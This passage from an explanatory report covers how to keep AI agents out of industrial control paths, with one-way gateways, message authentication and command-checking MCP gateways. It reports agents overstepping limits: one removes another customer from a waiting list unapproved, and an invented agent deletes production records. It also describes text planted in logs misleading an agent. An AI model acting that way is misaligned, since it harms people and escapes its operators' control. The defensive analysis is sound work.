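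It is tedious for an operator to retype the agent's recommended number into the SCADA software, but doing so keeps the return path from the agent to the control system closed. If the software could import the recommendation as a file, an intruder who controlled the agent could put something other than the recommendation in the file.

The design weakens confidentiality. A copy of the plant's readings contains some of the site-specific knowledge that an attacker would otherwise have to gather inside, and CISA warns that centralised operational data can help attackers plan more targeted damage. The agencies therefore suggest exporting only the summaries or values that the AI system needs, through a staging area that keeps a log. For the tank, hourly levels and flows would probably be enough, without the PLC's program or list of memory cells.

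### One-way gateways

An owner can use hardware to make data flow only out of the plant by installing a one-way gateway, also called a data diode. NIST's glossary entry *unidirectional gateway* defines it as hardware that is physically unable to send anything back to the source network, plus software that copies databases across. Owl Cyber Defense's *Why Data Diodes Are Critical to Modern Critical Infrastructure Security* describes the company's version as a sending module and a receiving module. An optical fibre typically links such modules, with a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other.

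Most network software relies on replies, and TCP, which carries database traffic and Modbus over Ethernet, cannot open a connection without one. Software on the plant's side of the gateway therefore accepts the historian's data, acknowledges it locally and sends it across. Software on the far side rebuilds the database and answers the agent's queries from there. The sending software gets no confirmation that the data arrived, which OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, lists among the practical issues. One remedy is to send everything twice. If the link loses one packet in 10,000 at random, this reduces the loss to one in 100 million.

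A firewall is more flexible and passes or blocks traffic according to rules. One rule lets only the plant's side open connections, which NCSC recommends for all OT connections. But replies still come back through the firewall, and software inside the plant has to process them. An administrator can also change the rule by mistake, and an intruder with the administrator's password can change it deliberately. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes correct configuration as essential to a firewall's protection. NCSC notes that misconfiguring a data diode cannot restore two-way traffic.

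Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* says that the smallest industrial sites generally lack the expertise to understand NCSC's principles. It recommends one-way hardware, which Waterfall sells, as a powerful way to enforce them. A small water utility does have fewer people to maintain firewall rules, but it also has less money for special equipment.

A read-only setting in the agent's software gives less protection than either device. To read the tank's level over Modbus, the agent's software has to send a request into the control network, and the PLC answers. The Modbus adapter in *IndustriConnect* has a setting that disables writes, but the path to the PLC stays open, and anyone who takes over the adapter can use that path to send a write. With a one-way gateway, a program inside the plant has to make the read request instead.

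Agents can also bypass software limits even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

Vendors disagree about what to call devices that let data flow in only one direction. Owl Cyber Defense (2020) says "unidirectional gateway" is a name for products that do not meet the certification standard for true data diodes and may be any mix of hardware and software. NIST uses both terms for the same kind of device. A buyer therefore can't rely on the name and has to check whether hardware enforces the one-way flow.

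### A path that does not exist needs no authentication

The best argument for keeping agents out of the control path is that the plant then has no agent commands to authenticate. Authentication would require new or upgraded controllers, which may be 10 or 15 years away, whereas a plant can install a one-way gateway without changing any PLC. NIST notes that such a gateway between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model may protect everything at level 2 and below from an attack on the levels above.

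The gateway also blocks forged commands and commands from a misled agent equally well. Text planted in a maintenance log can still corrupt the agent's advice, but the agent cannot open a valve. This protection does not weaken as AI improves. A more capable model might find a flaw in a firewall's software, but it cannot send data through a fibre with no transmitter at the model's end.

NCSC points out that a site under attack can cut its other connections and keep sending readings out through a one-way data diode, so people elsewhere can still see what the plant is doing.

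A one-way gateway protects only the path it closes. The intruders in Lviv probably came in through a router, and those in Poland through remote-access equipment. A data diode for an agent's readings would have made no difference if those connections had stayed open. Stuxnet reached a network that had no internet connection. A PLC behind a one-way gateway still acts on any well-formed message, so the owner has to find the other ways in, including the laptops and removable drives that people carry past the gateway.

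### Remote control

Many sites need remote control. Maroochy Shire had 142 pumping stations, too many for a council to post an operator at each one. The one-way design still allows remote control because the gateway sits between the control network and the offices, so a control room on the plant's side can command distant stations. However, the design does not protect the link between the control room and the stations, which Vitek Boden used in 2000.

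The objection is stronger when commands must come from outside, for instance when a manufacturer's engineer repairs a turbine from another country. For this, NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which an intermediate system in the DMZ checks the engineer's login and relays the session to the equipment. The owner enables the connection only when somebody needs it and records what happens. The plant can give people this access without giving it to agents, but it then has a path in from outside, and its security depends on software again.

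Owl proposes a pair of data diodes, one in each direction, with fixed controls over the types of data that may cross. The company says this is as secure as anything built from unidirectional gateways. NCSC considers such a pair an "anti-pattern", a design to avoid, when software on the plant's side processes the incoming data and manages the two-way exchange. NCSC has the better argument, because two one-way links carry commands in just as a single two-way link does, and the hardware no longer guarantees anything about what the software will accept. For two-way traffic, NCSC prefers a design in which hardware checks the structure of incoming data before any software inside reads it. A setpoint of 35 metres can still pass that check, so deciding which values to let through requires a gateway that checks each command.

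### Benefits that depend on speed

Putting a person in the control path adds delay, which matters little for some uses. CISA gives a hypothetical example in which AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. If the data takes an hour to reach the AI system and produce a warning, the delay uses up about 0.14 per cent of those 30 days.

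Agents were never suited to the fastest control loops. CISA notes that some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models themselves, for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. These models act quickly without a connection to the office network. They are also far narrower than an agent, and engineers can test them before installing them.

The real loss is in cases between these extremes. An agent might save electricity by adjusting a water network's setpoints every five minutes as prices and demand change. That makes 288 changes a day, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than nine and a half hours. The plant can recover part of the benefit by having an engineer approve a full day's schedule proposed by the agent, or by running an ordinary optimisation program inside the control network. Neither responds to unexpected changes as well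 as an agent that adjusts the setpoints directly. CISA and its partners do not estimate how much benefit plants would give up, so the size of this loss is unknown.

### Agents on engineers' laptops

A ban on agents in the control path may fail because the agents are already there. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* describes "shadow AI access", in which an engineer installs a report-writing or log-analysis agent on a laptop that also connects to SCADA screens. The agent works within the engineer's session and can do whatever the engineer can. Multi-factor login does not stop it, because the engineer has already logged in.

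In one of the article's two scenarios, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow laptop. The agent deletes large files that look unused, including production records on a shared drive that the engineer had opened through a remote session. Both scenarios are invented, and the article cites no recorded incident or survey. The article recommends access control, and nearly the same text appears on the blog of Cyolo, which sells access-control products. But an agent could plausibly cause this kind of damage without anyone intending harm.

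A one-way gateway only partly helps keep agents out of the control path. The most capable models run in their developers' data centres, so an agent that depends on such a model stops working on a laptop connected only to an isolated control network. But smaller models can run on the laptop itself, and an engineer who works from the office through a remote session is connected to the office and control networks at once.

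The agencies reply that owners should control the devices as well as the network. NCSC applies a principle called browse-down, which requires the device that manages a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system. In practice, engineers manage systems from dedicated workstations, and an owner who takes the rule seriously would allow no agent on them. CISA (2026) and several other US departments followed in April with a guide to zero trust in OT, an approach that checks each request instead of trusting everything inside the network. NIST cautions that some OT components, such as PLCs, may not fully support zero trust, and suggests applying it to compatible devices, which are typically at the higher levels of the Purdue model.

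NIST also advises keeping the physical key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. An agent on a laptop can't turn the key, so on many PLCs it can't change the program, though the controller still accepts new setpoints.

Agents can also arrive inside products the plant buys. CISA reports that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It advises buyers to ask whether the product can work offline and to insist on being able to turn the AI features off.

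### Bad advice

Keeping the agent away from the valve does not help if a person follows its bad advice. In the other scenario from Manufacturing Business Technology, a technician loses her connection to an engineering system after a software update. An agent advises her to remove the update. Doing so restores the connection but reopens a serious security hole that the update had closed.

CISA acknowledges that staff may misread what an AI system tells them, and that those who rely on it heavily may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. The agencies recommend training, written procedures and AI systems that show their reasons. The change process also helps, because a second person may ask what the update was for before anyone removes it. People in a hurry skip that step, as the technician in the story did. People may not be able to stop a bad command in time, but having a person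 type each change limits how many mistakes the agent can cause in an hour.

### Which uses remain

The table applies the rule strictly, with a one-way gateway and no exceptions for agents.

| Use of an agent | Allowed? | How it works, or what replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Yes | The agent reads the copy and staff schedule the repair |
| Summarising alarms and logs | Yes | The agent reads the copy, with a short delay |
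| Recommending a setpoint or a daily schedule | Yes | An engineer approves it and an operator enters it |
| Drafting changes to a PLC's program | Yes | Engineers test the draft on separate equipment and load it themselves |
| Adjusting setpoints every few minutes | No | A fixed program inside the control network |
| Restarting equipment after a fault, with nobody present | No | Conventional automation, or a person |
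| Repairing equipment remotely for a manufacturer | No | A person using a brokered connection |
| Making safety decisions | No | The safety instrumented system and trained staff |

Most current AI uses in plants that CISA lists fall in the upper half of the table, so few owners would have to give up anything they already have. Owners would have to give up more in a factory where agents call the functions of production machines directly, as in some of the research systems. An owner who wants that has to let messages reach the machines, which then need a way to check which messages are authorized.

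## The case for authenticating every control message

Where agents do send commands to machines, a machine can refuse any message whose source it can't verify. ODVA's *Overview of CIP Security* (2023) describes the goal as devices that can defend themselves and the communications between them. ODVA is an association that maintains several industrial protocols, including EtherNet/IP, which is common in factories. Because the receiving machine checks each message, the protection doesn't depend on how an intruder got in. Vitek Boden, the intruders in Lviv and the London car thieves took different routes, but all relied on equipment that accepted unsigned messages.

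### How a receiver checks a signed message

Suppose the water tank's PLC and the gateway that sends its setpoints share a secret key, k. Before the gateway sends the new level of 3.5 metres, it computes a code from the key and the message:

t = MAC(k, d, m, v)

Here d identifies the type of message, m is the content, and v is a counter that goes up by one with each message. MAC stands for message authentication code. The gateway sends the message, the counter and the code t. The PLC repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and acts on the message only if it gets the same code. If somebody changes 3.5 to 5.3 on the way, the codes no longer match.

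The counter prevents replay. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026), in *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, point out that a recorded message still carries a valid code, so an intruder can resend it without knowing the key. A genuine command that filled the tank on Saturday would fill it again on Monday. The PLC therefore remembers the last counter value it accepted and rejects any message whose value isn't higher. An intruder can't raise the counter in the recording, because the code covers the counter. The code also covers the message type, so nobody can reuse a valid code for tank 2 on a command to tank 12.

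When devices share a key, any device that can check a message can also forge one. This hardly matters between two devices, but in a car many units may need to read the same message. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) notes that if a group shares one key, any compromised member can pose as the sender. A hacked entertainment unit with the key for wheel-speed messages could sign false speeds.

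A key pair avoids the problem. The sender signs each message with a private key that only it holds, and receivers check the signature with a public key that can't be used to sign. But these signatures are longer (64 bytes in several common schemes) and take more computation, so small devices mostly use shared keys.

### Fitting a code into eight bytes

Carmakers have very little room for message authentication. Their main standard for it is Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), from AUTOSAR, an association of carmakers and suppliers that sets common software standards. *Beyond Ethernet* (Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecOC has been in use for over a decade, in hundreds of millions of automotive systems. Three of the paper's six authors work for Bosch, which developed CAN.

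A classic CAN frame carries at most 8 bytes of data, or 64 bits, while the full code is 128 bits long. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) therefore lets the sender shorten it. In the specification's Profile 1, the sender transmits 24 bits of the code and the lowest 8 bits of the counter, which leaves

64 − 24 − 8 = 32 bits

or 4 bytes for the data. Security takes up half the space.

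A random 24-bit code has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being correct. At 100 tries a second, a forger would need about 47 hours on average to get one message accepted, and would then have to start again for the next. The car could also detect the attack from the millions of wrong codes and respond, if its designers had built it to do so. AUTOSAR cites NIST's view that codes of 64 bits or more give sufficient protection against guessing. Guessing a 64-bit code at the same rate would take almost 6 billion years on average, but the code would fill the whole frame. AUTOSAR leaves the choice of a shorter code to the "careful judgment" of a security expert.

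The receiver has to work out the full counter from the 8 bits it gets. Under Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's rule, it takes the smallest number above the last accepted value that ends in those bits. If the last accepted value was 1,000, its lowest 8 bits equal 232. The next genuine frame carries 233, so the receiver arrives at 1,001. If an intruder replays frame 1,000, the receiver gets 232 again, arrives at 1,256 and computes a code that doesn't match. The receiver can lose up to 255 frames in a row and still recover the right number. SecOC also lets a receiver try several possible counter values before it drops a message, which helps after lost frames but gives a forger more chances. If it tries three values, a random code passes about once in 5.6 million attempts.

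Both ends also have to remember the counter when the power goes off, or an intruder could interrupt the power and replay old traffic. AUTOSAR's specification relies on a separate software component to supply the counter. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha built their own solution for CAN FD, a newer version of CAN whose frames hold up to 64 bytes of data. They use 46 of those bytes for the message itself, 2 for the counter and 16 for a full 128-bit code. About once every 1,024 frames, each end saves a number safely above the current counter in flash memory, and after a reboot it starts from that number.

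The drawback is that a restarted receiver may reject up to 1,536 genuine frames. At 100 frames a second, that means up to about 15 seconds without commands, which is far too long for a brake. Saving the counter every 16 frames would reduce the maximum loss to 24 frames, or about a quarter of a second, but under the same wear assumptions the flash memory would last 47 days instead of 8.3 years.

The two researchers tested the design on a laboratory bench, with the sender and receiver on one chip and a separate device to record and replay the traffic. They recorded torque commands for highway driving and replayed them during braking. The receiver acted on every replayed command when it had no protection, but with the protection on it rejected them all and still accepted every genuine command. In a simulation, encrypting and checking a frame added about 1.3 microseconds, less than 1 per cent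 of the frame's transmission time.

Signing does not keep a network running, because an intruder without the key can still flood a CAN cable with traffic. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha state that their design doesn't protect against this. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences and found that 88 proposed defences mainly for message integrity, while only 5 did so for network availability. Integrity has several effective defences, and they conclude that CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests. The remaining gaps come from causes that other vehicle networks share, such as many devices using one channel, so replacing CAN with a newer network would not close them.

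### Secure versions of industrial protocols

Most industrial messages have more room for an authentication code than a CAN frame does, and secure versions of the main protocols have existed for years. The table compares four of these secure versions.

| Secure version | What it protects | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Origin and integrity of messages, with protection against replay | A key shared in advance by the control centre and the station | Content is readable; the station can't identify the user |
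| CIP Security | Origin, integrity and, if wanted, confidentiality; user logins | Devices that support it, and usually certificates | Older devices on the same network |
| Modbus Security | Origin, integrity, confidentiality and replay; roles for senders | Ethernet, and a certificate at each end | Serial cables; the rules for roles differ by product |
| OPC UA | Origin and integrity, with or without encryption; user logins | Certificates for the programs at both ends | An owner can also run it with no security |

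DNP3 links control centres with substations and pumping stations. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, calls it the most widely used utility protocol in North America. The secure version requires little of a utility. *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) permits pre-shared keys because many utilities may not want more sophisticated credential management. It also specifies how a secure device should handle one without authentication. In 2014, EPRI organised a demonstration in which existing products from several vendors worked together.

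But DNP3 Secure Authentication shows only which control centre sent a command. Its designers once tried to identify individual users by giving each a separate key. The blogger blytkerchan (2019) explains in *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* that the control centre's software had to know all these keys, so it could impersonate any user without that person's knowledge. The committee responsible for the protocol decided to withdraw the feature. A pumping station can therefore verify that a command came from the control centre but can't determine whether it came from the night operator or an agent using the same software. The DNP Cybersecurity Task Force, which maintains the secure version, also develops a separate protocol for managing authorisation, according to the DNP Users Group's *Cybersecurity Program*.

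Modbus Security offers more to an owner who wants to limit an agent. The protocol, specified in Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), sends the old Modbus message unchanged through TLS. Both ends must present a certificate, a signed electronic document that ties a public key to its owner. The sender's certificate can also contain a role, such as "Operator". The receiving device can check whether that role permits each requested action, and it returns an error code if it does not.

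For the tank, the owner could give the agent's gateway a certificate with its own role. The PLC might let this role read levels and write one setpoint, and reserve everything else for engineers. If an intruder took over the gateway, the PLC would still refuse any command outside the role. Plain Modbus can't provide this kind of authorisation at the machine. However, the specification leaves the rules for each role to the product, and a device may not enforce roles at all. Before buying, the owner has to ask whether the PLC can restrict a role to one memory cell or only to whole categories of action. The role also doesn't show which person asked the agent for the change, unless each person's requests use a separate certificate.

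The secure version of Modbus covers only Ethernet connections. *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide*, a draft standard by Liu, Yang and colleagues (August 2026), notes that Modbus over serial cables, which can run for more than a kilometre, still has no standardised protection. A cable that long may extend outside the locked building that was supposed to protect it.

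CIP Security is ODVA's addition to EtherNet/IP and related protocols. According to GlobalSpec's *New CIP Security pull model for configuration data available*, it uses TLS, certificates and the login standards many websites use, and devices can now fetch their own security settings, which makes a broken device easier to replace. Devices with little computing power can use a reduced version, in which a gateway can handle user logins for them.

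### Why few plants use them

On 10 February 2026, CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, a study based on interviews with owners and operators of plants in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. WaterISAC's summary for water utilities, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), reports that cost, complexity and operational risk hold operators back, rather than a lack of technical solutions. Help Net Security reports that the operators wanted authentication and integrity checks, particularly message signing.

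Cost was a primary barrier. Operators said that upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the original component, sometimes with licence fees on top. For a plant with 200 PLCs that cost $3,000 each, the upgrade could cost $600,000, before any spending on training or a certificate system.

Certificates also create continuing work. The sample certificate in the Modbus Security specification is valid for one year. If the plant followed that example, its staff would renew almost four certificates a week, or 3,000 over a 15-year service life. Software can automate much of this, but someone has to be responsible for the software and notice when it fails. In the plants CISA studied, operators looked after the field devices and security teams looked after the certificates, but neither group always had full responsibility for renewing them. Most operators found the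 system difficult to run without outside help.

Operators also feared that a device would drop a critical safety message because somebody had forgotten to renew a certificate. Office networks have the same problem, but there it usually only inconveniences a user. Some operators considered not enforcing expiry dates at first, then tightening the rules as they gained confidence.

CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buyers' guide written with partners in several countries, recommends products whose certificates "fail loudly" but let critical processes continue. As an interim measure, it suggests a mode that logs an expired certificate but still lets the message through. SecOC has a similar option for cars that lets a receiver accept messages that failed authentication.

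These exceptions give up different amounts of protection. A sender with an expired certificate can still prove that it holds the private key, but the plant can no longer be sure that the sender is entitled to use it, so somebody has to cancel old certificates by hand. That assurance would have mattered with a former contractor such as Boden. A device that also accepts messages with a wrong code, or with none, gives up authentication completely, because a forger can leave the code out. An owner who is worried about certificates expiring can safely relax the date check for a while, but not the code check.

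Operators also worried that devices with weak processors would be too slow if they had to sign and check every message. IEC 61850, a family of standards for electrical substations, requires certain protection messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds. In the CAN FD design, signing and checking took about 1.3 microseconds, less than one two-thousandth of that limit. That design used dedicated hardware and a shared key on a different kind of network, so the figure is weak evidence of how a 15-year-old relay would perform. But it suggests that the obstacle is old processors rather than cryptography itself. CISA asks manufacturers to publish performance data, which would let buyers check whether a particular device is fast enough.

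CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) reports that equipment's security features are often disabled to simplify integration or to keep older devices working. *Secure by Demand* describes how a new device's security is switched off at installation so that it can communicate with older devices, then stays off for the life of the product. By the time the last old device is gone, switching everything over requires a separate project.

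### Tunnels around old equipment

If a PLC can't check a code, another device can check it instead. CISA calls this the next best solution when a secure protocol isn't available. For the tank, the owner would install one security gateway at the control room and another near the PLC. The first gateway sends the ordinary Modbus message through a TLS tunnel, which authenticates both ends and encrypts the traffic between them. The second checks the message, unwraps it and forwards it to the PLC as plain Modbus. Neither the PLC nor the SCADA software has to change.

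A tunnel protects the part of the route that an owner controls least, such as a telephone company's network between two sites. CISA wants encryption for all traffic entering or leaving the control network, especially when it crosses someone else's lines. A tunnel would also help on a radio link, but only if the station rejected messages sent outside the tunnel. If the old radio stayed connected for emergencies, an intruder could bypass the tunnel by using that radio.

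The message is still unprotected between the last gateway and the PLC, so the distance between them matters. A gateway in the same locked cabinet as the PLC leaves a metre of exposed cable, while one at the plant's entrance may leave hundreds of devices exposed to each other. The tunnel also carries whatever the control room's computer sends, including a bad setpoint.

*Secure by Demand* suggests a way to shrink the unprotected part over time. When a device fails, the owner replaces it with one that communicates securely by default and has a small built-in translator for the older devices around it. Each replacement moves the end of the tunnel closer to the remaining old equipment, and the owner never has to replace everything at once.

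### Segmentation and monitoring as the cheaper choice

Many operators in CISA's study preferred to spend their money on segmentation, which divides a network into zones with controlled crossings, and on continuous monitoring. They saw the costs as more predictable and easier to justify. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), Richard Groome of e2e-assure, a security company that sells monitoring, says that limited hardware, vendor restrictions or the boundaries of a safety certification sometimes make it impossible to add cryptography to old equipment. If an owner can't change the protocol, he says, the answer is more "visibility, monitoring and assurance around it".

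Groome is right about old equipment. One firewall can protect a zone with 200 PLCs, usually for far less than $600,000. It also limits problems that signing doesn't affect, such as a flood of traffic from the office network. CISA itself calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT.

But the same guidance says that segmentation alone is "not foolproof", because people bridge isolated networks and misconfigure the rules that separate zones. *Secure by Demand* reports that CISA and its partners have consistently observed accidental breaks in segmentation. After such a break, an intruder inside the zone can command every PLC that doesn't authenticate messages. Signing matters most in this situation, so the effectiveness of intact segmentation is a poor argument against signing.

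Monitoring usually raises an alarm only after a message has arrived, and in Kyiv the breakers opened as soon as they received the command. Monitoring can still catch preparations for an attack, and it can reveal some forgeries without cryptography. CISA suggests checking timing, because if a device seems to send messages too often, some may come from an impostor. This works well on control networks, where traffic is very regular, but an intruder who sends a single well-timed message may go unnoticed. An agent that changes setpoints at irregular times would also make normal traffic harder to define.

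The operators' preference reflects price and predictability, and neither they nor Groome offers a measurement of reduced harm. The cost of authentication depends heavily on when an owner adds it. Segmentation is the better purchase for a PLC that will run for another ten years. If the owner is about to replace the PLC anyway, the extra cost is only the price difference between a product with secure communication and one without, plus the work on certificates.

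CISA's advice fits this division fairly well. The agency tells owners to sign OT communications broadly, encrypt only sensitive content, and begin with remote access and firmware uploads. Firmware is a device's basic software, and a false version can change everything the device does, so signing a few uploads a year prevents more harm than signing thousands of level readings. Passwords and key exchanges need encryption. The zero trust guidance also recommends hiding addresses and action codes, which reveal what a command is meant to do, but does not recommend encrypting many frequently updated process values because the benefit is too small.

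Signing also helps monitoring. A monitoring system can still read a command that sets the tank to 3.5 metres, and it can also rely on the sender's name. Owners who choose Modbus Security lose some of this benefit. Its tunnel normally hides the content, so they have to monitor at one end of the tunnel.

Priorities differ for an agent and a sensor because the link between the agent's gateway and the PLC carries commands. The gateway is usually new, and there may be only one, so an owner can sign messages on that link long before signing those in the rest of the plant. This helps only if the PLC, or a small gateway beside it, rejects unsigned commands from every other sender, including the old SCADA software. Otherwise, an attacker can still forge commands from those senders.

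### Laws that put the duty on manufacturers

According to *Secure by Demand*, the cost of industrial security falls disproportionately on owners and operators, although manufacturers are in the best position to improve the products. A utility that buys 20 PLCs can't make a manufacturer redesign them. Three sets of rules are meant to shift this burden, and none names a particular protocol.

UN Regulation 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks, and to show how it dealt with the risks of each vehicle type before it can sell that type. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's annex requires vehicles to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages they receive from outside. For malicious messages on the internal network, such as CAN, it requires manufacturers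 only to consider measures to detect them, so a carmaker can comply without signing every CAN frame. This is a significant gap because the thieves in London exploited the internal network. Many manufacturers nevertheless use SecOC for important messages.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network, including PLCs and industrial gateways. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, prevent unauthorised access, and protect commands and settings against unauthorised changes. A PLC that accepts a setpoint from any sender would be hard to reconcile with these duties unless the manufacturer could justify it in the product's risk assessment. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet the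 design requirements from 11 December 2027. The industry is already preparing, and GlobalSpec presents CIP Security as a way to do so.

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from 20 January 2027, covers machines themselves, including industrial robots. Its safety requirements cover tampering. Connecting a remote device to a machine must not lead to a dangerous situation, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create one. A manufacturer could meet this requirement with signed commands, but also with a physical limit that makes a forged command harmless. For a robot controlled by an AI agent, a physical limit has the advantage of also working against commands that carry a valid signature.

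These laws affect new products much sooner than existing plants. The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements don't apply to a PLC sold before December 2027 unless someone later modifies it substantially, and owners don't have to remove one that works. A PLC installed in November 2027 with a service life of 15 years would still be running in 2042. WaterISAC expects the industry to deal with insecure protocols for decades. In the United States, CISA's guidance on secure communication is voluntary, so an American utility that wants it has to require it in purchase contracts or rely on manufacturers selling the same product in the US and Europe.

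## The case for a gateway that checks each command

If an agent asks for a tank level of 35 metres and its gateway signs the command, the signature is valid but the tank still overflows. Gateway builders therefore want to check what a command would do as well as who sent it. They think an agent may operate equipment as long as every command passes through one point that can block it.

The gateway is a convenient place for this check because an owner can add rules to it without changing a PLC, and it can still identify where a request came from. Its rules are also ordinary program code. Text planted in a maintenance log may lead a language model to request 35 metres of water in the tank, but it has no effect on code that compares that number with a limit.

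### What MCP requires and what it leaves to the server

In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, access control is optional (*Authorization*, 2026). Its access rules are written for servers that agents reach over HTTP, the web's protocol. A server that the agent's software starts on the same computer it runs on should instead take its credentials from the "environment", meaning settings stored on that computer. On an engineer's laptop, these credentials may be the engineer's own passwords.

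If an MCP server applies the authorisation rules, the agent's software must send an access token with every request. The token is a digital pass issued by a separate authorisation server. The MCP server must reject a token that has expired or that belongs to a different server. A token can carry scopes, which are named permissions. If an agent calls a tool that its token's scopes don't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scopes. Software acting for a user should then request a new token that includes them.

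The normal response to a refusal is to ask for more permissions. This is convenient for an archive of documents, but if an authorisation server automatically grants such requests for a valve, permissions no longer limit what the agent can do with it. The specification doesn't cover how an authorisation server decides, so the plant's owner has to choose which requests it should grant.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs, limit how often agents call tools and "implement proper access controls". It doesn't define "proper", which would be hard to do in a standard that covers both weather forecasts and valves. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny calls. Akamai, which sells network security, studied the new version of the protocol before its release. According to SecurityWeek, Akamai concluded that the protocol removes several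 kinds of vulnerability but creates new areas where security "depends heavily on implementation quality".

The July version also makes it easier to put a gateway in front of the server. Each HTTP request now carries the tool's name in a header, so the gateway can refuse a tool without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Server developers can also have some of a tool's arguments copied into headers, but only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore check a level of 3,500 millimetres, but not one of 3.5 metres sent as a decimal number.

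### Products that already let agents write

Some industrial MCP servers give agents write access by default. One is *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp 2.0.0-preview.4*, a preview released in September 2026 by the OPC Foundation, the association behind OPC UA. It lets an agent write values, call a machine's functions and control robots, though the owner can choose a smaller set of tools when starting it. It also runs locally by default, and MCP's access rules don't apply to servers run that way. Its listing shows only 165 downloads across three preview versions.

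The open-source *winccoa ae js mcpserver* connects agents to WinCC OA, a SCADA product from Siemens. Agents can read, write and create datapoints, the named values in the SCADA system. The server requires an access token, and an owner can load only the tools that are needed. It also accepts plant-specific rules, but as "AI guidance", or instructions for the model. A model will usually follow these, but a misled model may not, so they are not equivalent to a limit in the gateway.

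Inductive Automation has taken a more cautious approach with Ignition, its SCADA platform. Its *MCP Module Early Access* describes a module that comes without tools, and engineers write a script for each one they want. The setup example exposes every tool in a project to any authenticated caller, although an owner can list permitted tools individually. In the company's survey of early users, about 80 per cent wanted help developing projects, such as writing scripts and building operator screens. The company plans a full release in February 2027, with some ready-made tools.

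nodeblue-ai offers a separate MCP server for Ignition that keeps live writes off by default. According to Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering*, engineers approve everything its assistant produces before the software applies it. With defaults this different, "supports MCP" on a data sheet tells a buyer almost nothing about what an agent will be able to move.

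### The checks, one at a time

Suppose an owner wants an agent only to adjust the level of tank 2 between 1.0 and 4.0 metres. The gateway's first control is a narrow permission that expires. If the agent gets a new token every eight hours, an intruder who steals one at a random moment can use it for four hours on average. With 15-minute tokens, the average falls to seven and a half minutes, unless the intruder can also renew them. MCP allows a server to show an agent only the tools its scopes permit, so an agent with read-only access need not see the write tool.

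Next, the gateway offers named operations in place of raw addresses. Modbus has 65,536 addresses for the memory cells that hold numbers, and each cell can take 65,536 values, so a tool that writes any value to any address accepts about 4.3 billion commands. A tool called "set level of tank 2" that accepts whole millimetres between 1,000 and 4,000 allows only 3,001, and an engineer can think through what the extremes would do. Somebody has to define these operations for each machine. OPC Foundation (2026) has begun to convert more than 430 standard descriptions of industrial equipment into forms that agents can use, which should reduce the work. Named operations don't restrict the agent if the gateway also offers a general write tool.

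The gateway then checks types and physical units. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a system (DCP) for connecting language models to small devices, and gives the example of a model that sends 72 degrees Fahrenheit to a heater that uses Celsius. In DCP, each number has a declared unit, which is included in the tool description given to the model. This makes mistakes less likely but doesn't catch all of them. If the intended level in a tank is 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) and the agent sends 3.5 to a controller that uses metres, the number is within the permitted range and the tank fills to more than three times the intended level. A gateway can catch this only if the agent has to send the unit with the number.

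A gateway can easily enforce ranges, but its response to a bad value also matters. MCP recommends returning errors such as "value out of range" to the model so that it can correct itself. In Yang's tests, models told to set a lamp's brightness to 200 per cent mostly sent 100. An agent that had mistakenly settled on 35 metres might likewise send 4.0, the highest level allowed, when the operator wanted 3.5. No range check would catch the new value, because it is within the limits. Where such an error matters, the gateway could report the original refusal to an operator as well as to the model.

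An agent can also do harm with permitted values by changing them too often. If it switches the setpoint back and forth between 1.0 and 4.0 metres while the water stands at 3.0, the controller from the earlier example will swing the inlet valve between shut and 80 per cent open. Limiting the size of each change isn't enough, because ten changes of 0.2 metres in one second add up to 2 metres. With a limit of six changes an hour as well, the setpoint can move by at most

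0.2 metres × 6 per hour = 1.2 metres per hour

DCP has no rate limits yet, and Yang lists them as an open design question. The July version of MCP complicates rate limiting because it dropped sessions so that any copy of a server can handle any request. Copies of the gateway therefore need to share one count. If an owner runs four copies and each keeps its own count, the agent can make 24 changes an hour instead of six.

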